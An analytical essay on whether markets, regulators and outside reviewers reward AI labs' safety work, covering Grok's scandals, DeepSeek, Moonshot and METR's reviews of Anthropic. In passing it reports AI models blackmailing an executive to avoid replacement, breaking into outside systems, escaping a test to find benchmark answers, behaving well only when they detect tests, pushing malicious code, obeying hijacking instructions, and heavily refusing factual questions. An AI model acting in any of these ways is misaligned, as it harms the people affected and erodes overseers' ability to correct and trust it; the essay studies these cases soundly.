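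Shareholders also have a limited financial interest in preventing catastrophe, because they can lose no more than they invested. An investor with $10,000 in Anthropic shares who thinks there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that would make them worthless should be willing to pay about $100 a year to prevent it. Her financial interest is the same $100 whether the accident would bankrupt one company or kill a million people, though she may care a great deal about those people for other reasons.

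### Which kinds of safety earn money

Business customers pay for reliability and data protection, and enforce both through tests and contracts. They probably also pay for chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but only enough to avoid embarrassment. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards against catastrophic misuse and, judging by the retention rule, will probably resist any that weaken their data protection. Consumers also rewarded a refusal, but by the company rather than its chatbot, and there is little evidence that they paid for it. Investors value whichever of these protects revenue.

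None of the three groups has shown that it pays for alignment itself. They do have reasons to pay for avoiding visible accidents, and more accidents may become visible as agents do more work unsupervised. In the prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks. A customer can recognise such a break-in without understanding alignment, and may well switch suppliers afterwards.

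That gives labs a commercial reason to stop their agents from breaking into computers. The cheapest fix may be to tighten permissions or to train against the specific behaviour that caused the incident. Either could prevent the next incident and reassure customers without changing the model's underlying aims.

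## How models with few safeguards have sold

The theory's second premise is that buyers reward the safety they can see. If so, a lab that openly neglects safety should lose users, advertisers, business customers or contracts. xAI's chatbot Grok is a hard test of this premise, because xAI advertised Grok's lack of restraint and two scandals then made the results widely known.

### Grok's scandals and its sales

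xAI told the public from the start that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Virginia's attorney general quotes the line in a lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Later features went further. Grok's Spicy mode produces sexual images and videos, and its Unhinged mode gives the voice assistant a combative personality, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. Few people worked on limits. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, or about 28 million for each member of a team of three.

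The first scandal was the "MechaHitler" episode of July 2025, in which Grok praised Hitler on X, the social network owned by the same group of companies. The Pentagon still announced its contract with xAI soon afterwards, and advertisers and subscribers did not leave in large numbers. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its own share sale, reports that in 2025 advertising revenue grew by $116 million and revenue from X and Grok subscriptions grew by $365 million. A brief drop after the episode might not be visible in annual totals, but a lasting boycott would be.

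The second scandal did more harm to more people. In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools to make and edit images, and many used them to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle estimates that users made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

Paid Grok subscriptions more than doubled over the following quarter, from about 0.9 million at the end of December to 1.9 million at the end of March. X's own subscriptions rose only from 4.1 million to 4.4 million. The scandal may have sold Grok subscriptions, and Virginia's attorney general comes close to saying so. After the outcry, xAI limited making and editing images to paying users, and the attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that this "simply made that generation profitable".

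But the March figure also includes SuperGrok Lite, a basic tier that was not in the December figure. Some of the new subscribers presumably came for that tier, and others may have wanted a better model or harmless pictures. Even if all 1.9 million had subscribed to make sexual images, they would have been less than 2% of the 117 million people who used Grok's AI features each month, a figure the investor Tunguz took from the prospectus. The subscription figures are good evidence that the scandal did not drive paying users away, but much weaker evidence that it attracted them.

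Advertisers may have reacted more strongly. Advertising revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $100 million lower than a year earlier. SpaceX blamed a rebuild of its advertising system, which it said had briefly disrupted sales. That may be the whole explanation, but SpaceX was about to sell shares and had an incentive not to blame advertisers' concerns about safety. It also told investors that it had "a limited number of customers" for its AI products compared with some competitors. Cautious businesses may have been avoiding Grok, or the number may have been limited because xAI, Grok's developer, was founded in 2023 and entered the business market late.

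Later revenue figures are a poor measure of Grok's sales because SpaceX's AI division also leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Gerut (2026) explains in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. The division's revenue rose ninefold in the year of the scandal, from $813 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Anthropic alone pays $15 billion a year, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. At an even rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the division's third-quarter revenue and over four times what the whole division earned in the first quarter. SpaceX therefore gets far more income from Anthropic, the lab best known for safety, than from Grok's subscribers.

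### What courts and regulators did to Grok

Governments responded faster than customers did. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January 2026. That month, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). xAI then limited the image tools to paying users and said it had added measures to block sexualised images of real people.

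xAI's response suggests that law mattered more than customers' disapproval. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that xAI said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. A company worried mainly about offended customers would have had little reason to limit the block to those places, since customers elsewhere could be offended too. But the public anger and the official investigations came within weeks of each other, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

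The changes were also incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit content on the platform in June. In July, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Virginia alleges that after X announced its restrictions in January, users could go to Grok's separate app and website instead. The company, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replies that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and it has sued at least three users. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, the first suit put the company in an awkward position because it was blaming a user for abuse images while other plaintiffs blamed the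 company.

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. If a court counted all 23,000 images as violations, which is unlikely for a single state, the penalty would be $57.5 million, less than 1% of what the AI division earned in one quarter. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in litigation, partly because of the image complaints. That is more than the growth in revenue from X and Grok subscriptions in all of 2025. Losing access to a large market, which SpaceX also listed as a risk, could cost even more.

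So weak safeguards did become expensive, but slowly, and mainly through courts and regulators. The European Commission's investigation was still unresolved in December 2026. Vergnolle notes that X had filed three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, that none assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". If a regulator relies on a company's own account of its risks, a careless company can delay the penalty for a long time.

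### DeepSeek: cheap, open and easy to misuse

DeepSeek never advertised its models' weak safeguards. When the Chinese lab released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. R1 was also open-weight, so users could run it without paying DeepSeek. Within about a week, DeepSeek's chat app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

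The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It reported that downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. It also found that when testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

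A second test concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain invisible text telling the bank's agent to send customers' details to an outside address. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey such instructions. CAISI has an interest in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants foreign buyers to choose American AI. But a gap as wide as the 94% to 8% in the first test is hard to attribute to bias.

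The hijacking result is more troubling for the theory. A business may ignore jailbreaks because it expects them to harm other people, but hijacking would harm the business itself, and companies still adopted the models. Many may not have known about the risk, since CAISI published its results eight months after R1 appeared. If so, buyers didn't see the difference in safety, which is a different problem from seeing it and not caring. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failing grades later still.

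Price explains a good deal of DeepSeek's success, though perhaps less than the launch prices suggest. CAISI found that one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's on average, partly because a model with a low price per token can use more tokens to finish a task. Openness was also attractive, because a bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers never has to send customer records to an outside company, and no supplier can withdraw the model or change it overnight. A model with poor safeguards against misuse can therefore be the safer purchase for data protection, which most businesses check first.

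In 2025, Microsoft distinguished between using DeepSeek's app and selling access to its R1 model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company did not let employees use the app because data might end up in China and Chinese propaganda might shape the answers. Microsoft still offered R1 to its cloud customers after running its own safety tests.

### People who do want fewer safeguards

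Some users go to real trouble to escape safeguards. Once a lab has published a model's weights, anyone with modest computing resources can train away most of its refusals and share the result. Unlike subscribing to Grok, finding, downloading and setting up one of these modified versions shows that a user prefers fewer safeguards, because the original model costs the same and is easier to get.

These users want to escape different restrictions, however. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's model that it had retrained to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors. A novelist may want a villain who can be cruel, and a security researcher may need working attack code to test a repair. The word "uncensored" covers all of these uses as well as help with a crime, so a lab could not tell from download counts how many customers it had lost because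 of its safeguards against serious harm.

The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Its *State of AI* study, published with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025, found that about half of the text handled by open-weight models on the service was role-play. Role-players have good reason to prefer a model that won't interrupt a scene with a warning. This is fairly direct evidence of demand for looser limits, but it comes from an unusual group, since large companies often buy from labs directly. A long romantic or fantasy chat also uses far more text than a short question about tax, so half of the text could come from a much smaller share of users.

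Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, serve the same demand. Character.ai, one of the largest, had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. That November, it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, after families had sued over harm to teenagers and the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry. Many of the young users objected. A competitor that ignored the lawsuits could have gained them as customers.

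### Why indifference would also weaken the theory

Among these cases, users show a clear wish for fewer safeguards mainly in role-play, companionship and sexual images. DeepSeek's users seem to have chosen it mostly for its price, openness and ability. This is better for public safety than a general dislike of safeguards would be, but it isn't enough to support the second premise.

The race-to-the-top theory requires safeguards to earn a lab at least as much as they cost. Suppose a lab has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and its safeguards cost $1 per subscriber per month. If customers don't care about the safeguards, the lab is $1,000 a month worse off than a careless one. If 5% of subscribers also leave because the model refuses too much, it loses up to another $1,000 a month in revenue. Even when customers are only indifferent, rivals have no commercial reason to copy the safeguards.

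Whether buyers are indifferent to safeguards or dislike them matters more for what could replace the missing reward. If buyers are indifferent, a law that made every lab spend the same $1 would put none of them at a disadvantage, and few customers would notice. If buyers dislike the safeguards, some will move to a foreign app or a modified open-weight model that the law can hardly reach. Amodei has complained that rivals sometimes advertise against Anthropic's strict biology filters, which suggests that even ordinary business customers are not always indifferent, at least when a filter interrupts legitimate work.

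Both cases are consistent with a weaker version of the premise, in which a minority of buyers care a great deal about safety. Hospitals and banks may be such a minority. They could support one or two careful labs indefinitely, but they put no pressure on a lab that earns its money from other customers.

### Why Moonshot cut its model's hacking skills

In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot voluntarily made its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of harm by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training before releasing the weights. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

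The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, so the version Moonshot released kept about five-sixths of the improvement. The method has one advantage over refusals, which people who modify the model can train away. If a model never learned a skill well, anyone who wants to add it has to supply the missing material and pay for the training.

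Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The scores fit that aim closely. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Kimi would have been better at hacking than V4.1-Flash without the curbs, but the released version is worse. An attacker therefore gains little from Kimi that DeepSeek had not already made available. By the same logic, Moonshot could release a model that is better at hacking as soon as another lab had done so.

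Customers are unlikely to have prompted Moonshot to cut the model's ability to break into software. Most of them want a model for ordinary programming, and Moonshot kept its programming ability largely intact. The model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The cut did the company little commercial harm, but there is no sign that buyers asked for it. Some would have preferred the stronger version, since the skills used to break into software also help its owners find and repair flaws. Moonshot itself made this argument for open weights.

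Law is a better candidate. About a week before the release, China proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that generate malware and restrictions on tools that look for vulnerabilities. Publishing weights for anyone to download could plausibly count as an export. But the measures were only a draft, and Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before they appeared, though a company based in Beijing may have known they were coming.

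Moonshot also had reason to worry about the US government. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and a wave of break-ins carried out with Kimi would have strengthened the case for tougher measures. The company's leaders may also have thought it wrong to release the stronger version. Anthropic had held back its Mythos models over the same danger, but there is no evidence that this influenced Moonshot. On the available evidence, political caution and conscience each explain the decision better than demand does.

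Moonshot also made the decision easy to see. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the skill unusually frank for a product launch. Anyone can compare the scores of 90.5% and 81%, though the test is Moonshot's own. It is harder to put a number on what had happened in August, when Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and went online to find the answers to a benchmark. Removing material about cyberattacks may make another escape less likely to succeed, but it does not reduce a model's tendency to cheat.

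## Publishing alignment research to turn hidden work into reputation

Buyers can compare how well two labs' models resist jailbreaks, but no score measures whether a model has the aims its developers intend. A lab can partly address this by publishing its alignment research. Specialists can judge the work, and their opinions reach people who can't. A doctoral student choosing an employer asks her supervisor which lab does serious research, a journalist phones a professor about a new model, and an official asks a technical adviser. Similarly, Darby and Karni's car owner pays a second mechanic to look at the gearbox.

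### How an expert's verdict travels

Labs publish their evidence for experts in papers and system cards, and Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, including that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A critic can point to the specific claim she rejects, which would be hard to do if Anthropic gave only a general assurance that Claude is safe.

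A reader's verdict is worth passing on only if she is free to criticise. Many of the best-qualified readers work at a lab, used to work at one or hope to, so there are fewer candid readers than there seem to be.

She also needs claims she can check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The researchers released the code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can test whether the tool works. But only Anthropic can look inside Claude, so outsiders can't repeat the most interesting result, which is that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test and didn't say so.

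Publishing bad news is the hardest requirement for a company. Suppose half of all new models have a serious flaw, and a lab's tests find the flaw 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the lab publishes whatever it finds, a clean system card lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 17%. If the lab hides half of its bad findings, a clean card lowers it only to 37.5%. If the lab hides all of them, every card is clean and the estimate stays at 50%. An honest lab therefore benefits from good results only if readers have seen it publish bad ones.

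### What the labs study

Delaney and colleagues counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to the middle of 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, and included a paper if it appeared on a lab's website or if its first author worked at the lab. They found 80 papers and put each in a single category, mostly by reading titles and abstracts.

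Learning from human feedback had 31 papers, interpretability 19, robustness (good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) 10, and safety evaluations 9. Those four areas made up 86% of the total. Power-seeking and honesty had three papers each. No paper dealt specifically with controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust, or with the risks from several AI systems interacting.

Delaney and colleagues' analysis of incentives explains much of this pattern. Better use of human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful within months. Robustness lets a lab sell to customers who can't tolerate surprises. Research on power-seeking mostly concerns future models, so it does little for a lab's reputation now, and some of the remedies would make agents less useful. Interpretability fits the pattern less well, because Anthropic had written most of the papers on it, and Delaney and colleagues noted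 that the company's history and values might explain this better than incentives common to all labs. They thought that few customers would notice progress in interpretability but that technical recruits would, and Amodei says this is what happened.

They expected three areas to stay neglected without outside funding: multi-agent safety, designs that are safe from the start, and the study of deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic has since done a good deal of work on deliberately misaligned models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on one, and the August Risk Report draws on Anthropic's experience of training them. So at least one lab put more into a kind of hidden work that the analysis had found little commercial reason to do.

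The number of papers is a crude measure of effort, since one paper may take a weekend and another two years. Computing power is a better measure, and in September 2026 Anthropic began to publish how it divides its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and research driven by AI used about 12%. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, more than half of it on research and development. If that July week was typical, safety work received more than $260 million of the total.

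A figure from a single week can't show whether hidden work has grown, since a smaller share of a much larger budget can still be an increase. The 6% also doesn't separate alignment research from work such as filters against misuse. It is Anthropic's own figure, though the company promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will monitor such numbers.

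OpenAI's best-known figure comes from July 2023, when it publicly pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team for aligning AI far beyond human ability. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Almost nobody outside OpenAI could see how much computing power the team received. At Google DeepMind, the main team working on catastrophic risks reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024, nearly doubling in total. One week's computing, a disbanded team and a growth rate are too different to rank the three labs by.

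### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's most famous alignment research began with an awkward disclosure in May 2025, when the company reported in a system card that Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test. A month later, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reported a larger experiment with 16 models from several developers.

The researchers gave each model access to the email of an invented company, let it send messages without approval, and instructed it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Although nobody suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek's R1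 in 79%.

The paper met the requirements fairly well. Lynch and colleagues released their code, and most of the models were on sale, so sceptics could run the test themselves. The researchers said they knew of no such case in real use and had left the models few other options. The results also reflected badly on Anthropic, whose flagship model tied for the highest blackmail rate. OpenAI's o3 blackmailed the executive in only 9% of runs, but the researchers had adapted the scenario for o3 because it misunderstood the original.

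The meaning of the result is less certain. When Claude Opus 4 wrote that it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive 55% of the time, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This may mean that models behave worse when they think the stakes are real, or that a model that goes along with a story goes along with all of it, including the blackmail the plot seems to invite. Outside experts could debate this because the paper reported both numbers.

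Most of the public heard only that AI would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Journalists reported the 96% blackmail rate more accurately than the conditions that produced it. Even so, the experiment did what Wei Dai recommends by turning an obscure worry about models' aims into something a legislator could understand in a minute. It also made Anthropic known as the lab that looks for such problems, although a reader who took the numbers at face value would have chosen OpenAI's models.

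### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, the two labs ran their own alignment tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each had relaxed some of its outer safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models, were at least as well aligned as Claude overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which readily helped testers who posed as people planning serious crimes, including developing biological weapons. OpenAI reported that Claude followed its operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

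A rival lab is an unusually good reader because it has the skill to find faults and, unlike most academics, a commercial reason to report them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites the exchange as an example of cross-testing, which he thinks can expose blind spots peculiar to one lab. He also thinks fear of competition law discourages such projects, and notes that Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows.

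But the arrangement also gave each lab a reason to be gentle, because each was about to publish a report on the other's models. The labs weren't on friendly terms, either. In early August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said that access for safety tests would continue. The exchange shows that experts at one lab can judge another lab's alignment tests, and that the lab with the stronger reputation for safety didn't clearly do better.

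### Interpretability turns to nearer problems

Interpretability is Amodei's main example of work that attracted recruits years before it had a commercial use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that Anthropic's team had spent the past year moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work and now puts more effort into research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

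Lindsey's first reason for the change is that Anthropic's current safety work needs interpretability, for example to catch misbehaviour as it happens and find its causes. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier models did, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more. When Claude broke into real companies' systems, investigators wanted to know what it had been "thinking". Lindsey also writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its primary defence.

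The translation tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built uses two models. One turns a pattern of internal activity into a short description, and the other is trained to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to contain much of what was in the pattern. But training doesn't directly reward the description for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings about Claude by other methods.

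An earlier audit shows why this kind of work matters, since it revealed misaligned behaviour that an outsider would have had no reason to suspect from the test score. Nanda and colleagues describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Lindsey's team suppressed the internal signal for "this is a test", misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%.

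This account comes from their own announcement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year before Lindsey's post. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. The technical explanation is more believable because two teams reached the same view, though both work for companies that sell models.

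Some in the field dispute that the old aim of a complete account is out of reach. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. In an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of them did. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it is right, Anthropic has lowered the priority of the complete account just as that account was becoming easier to produce. But Anthropic hasn't abandoned basic research. Ten days before Lindsey's post, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from its fellowship programme. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated ideas at once in at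 most about 1% of sampled cases.

Commercial motives could also explain the change. The post appeared two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and a monitor that catches an agent breaking into a customer's system protects sales in a way that a theory of neural networks does not. The timing is weak evidence, since the change had begun long before the share sale. Legibility bias and the technical explanation both predict a move towards quicker results.

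The new targets count somewhat against the commercial reading. The team wants to catch misalignment that models don't put into words, and customers can't see that work any better than they could see the old research. Anthropic also risked losing some of the admiration that the older work had earned among recruits. The main loss is patient work toward a fuller theory. A monitor that works on next year's models may fail on much stronger ones, and such a theory might have explained why.

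### Alarm as advertising

Critics see much of what Anthropic publishes as marketing. In June 2026, Stratechery sympathized with the cynics who call the company's statements "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing". In April, Anthropic had called Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release, and by June it was already selling Fable 5. A warning that a model is extraordinarily good at finding software flaws also advertises the model to a bank's security team.

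The charge is more plausible for warnings about ability than for warnings about aims. Warnings about aims would make strange advertisements, since no customer wants an agent that blackmails executives. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (October 2026) reported on a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test.

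Alarming claims can also hurt the company that makes them. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, and replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. This argument was hard to make because Anthropic had spent the spring explaining how dangerous such a model could be, and an official who had believed it in April had good reason to take a jailbreak seriously in June.

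This cost doesn't prove that the warnings were sincere, because Anthropic may not have expected it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of the nine decisions he listed. Stratechery argues that the cautious release of Mythos may well have been justified, and that Anthropic's belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively. On that reading, the warnings are both honest and good for sales. Readers can then check the claim regardless of the motive, if Anthropic has published enough information.

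### What stays unpublished

Labs have good reasons to keep some safety research private. Delaney and colleagues note that attackers could use a paper on a model's defences to get past them, and that rivals could use some safety research to build more capable models. Some researchers also don't want to write papers. Robustness was probably less neglected than its 10 papers suggested, because much of that research is useful to attackers and so may go unpublished.

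The worry about rivals is a problem for the race to the top. In Amodei's theory, published techniques spread because others can use them, but a company has most reason to withhold the techniques that others would most like to use. A lab that sincerely fears a faster race will also withhold them, so outsiders can't infer much about a lab's motive from its decision not to publish.

Other gaps exist because the lab itself doesn't know something. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which called this the most serious disclosure in the August Risk Report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),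 a security commentary from ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic missed the gap for eleven months and then revised its earlier rating for such weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but its previous Risk Report, in February, could not have disclosed it because the company had not yet noticed that the filters were off.

### What outside reviewers can correct

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, has done most of the outside checking of Anthropic's risk reports. It began in October 2025 by reviewing a pilot report on the danger that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work (METR, 2025). Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review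 of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places.

The May 2026 review was tougher. Anthropic had argued in February that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Members of the public who read only Anthropic's report would have reached the right conclusion for poor reasons, and few of them could have known this.

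Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

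METR's access to Anthropic has varied a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced that six METR staff already had nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

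That access soon led to a disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so the timing was inconvenient.

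Readers can't easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its overall conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore gets a second opinion from people who have seen the evidence, but now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

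In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the new access began, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some lab staff. An accountant with such ties to a company might have to refuse to audit it. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

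METR describes a related weakness in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies. METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with these companies. It let participants drop out silently, pushed back on redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. If a company with bad results can leave without anyone knowing, the industry looks better behaved to readers than it is.

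The published record only partly supports Gyges' conclusion. METR has rejected an argument, found a miscounted survey and contradicted Anthropic about a threshold, and a reviewer that only wanted to please would have done none of these. But Gyges is right about authority, since METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. METR also can't review everything. The reviews it lists cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, an area where Anthropic had gone eleven months without noticing that its filters were off.

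## Which practices rivals adopted and why

Outside review is one of the practices Amodei hopes other labs will copy. His theory assumes that they will copy such practices (the third premise) and that the practices they copy will reduce serious risk (the fourth). Labs publicly announce most of these steps, so readers can check both premises one practice at a time.

### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks were the most widely adopted practice. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta with its own framework in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

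METR looked for nine elements in each of the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some kind of oversight, and how the company will update the policy. Only nine set capability thresholds, eight describe when the company would halt development, and seven commit the company to tests designed to draw out everything a model can do.

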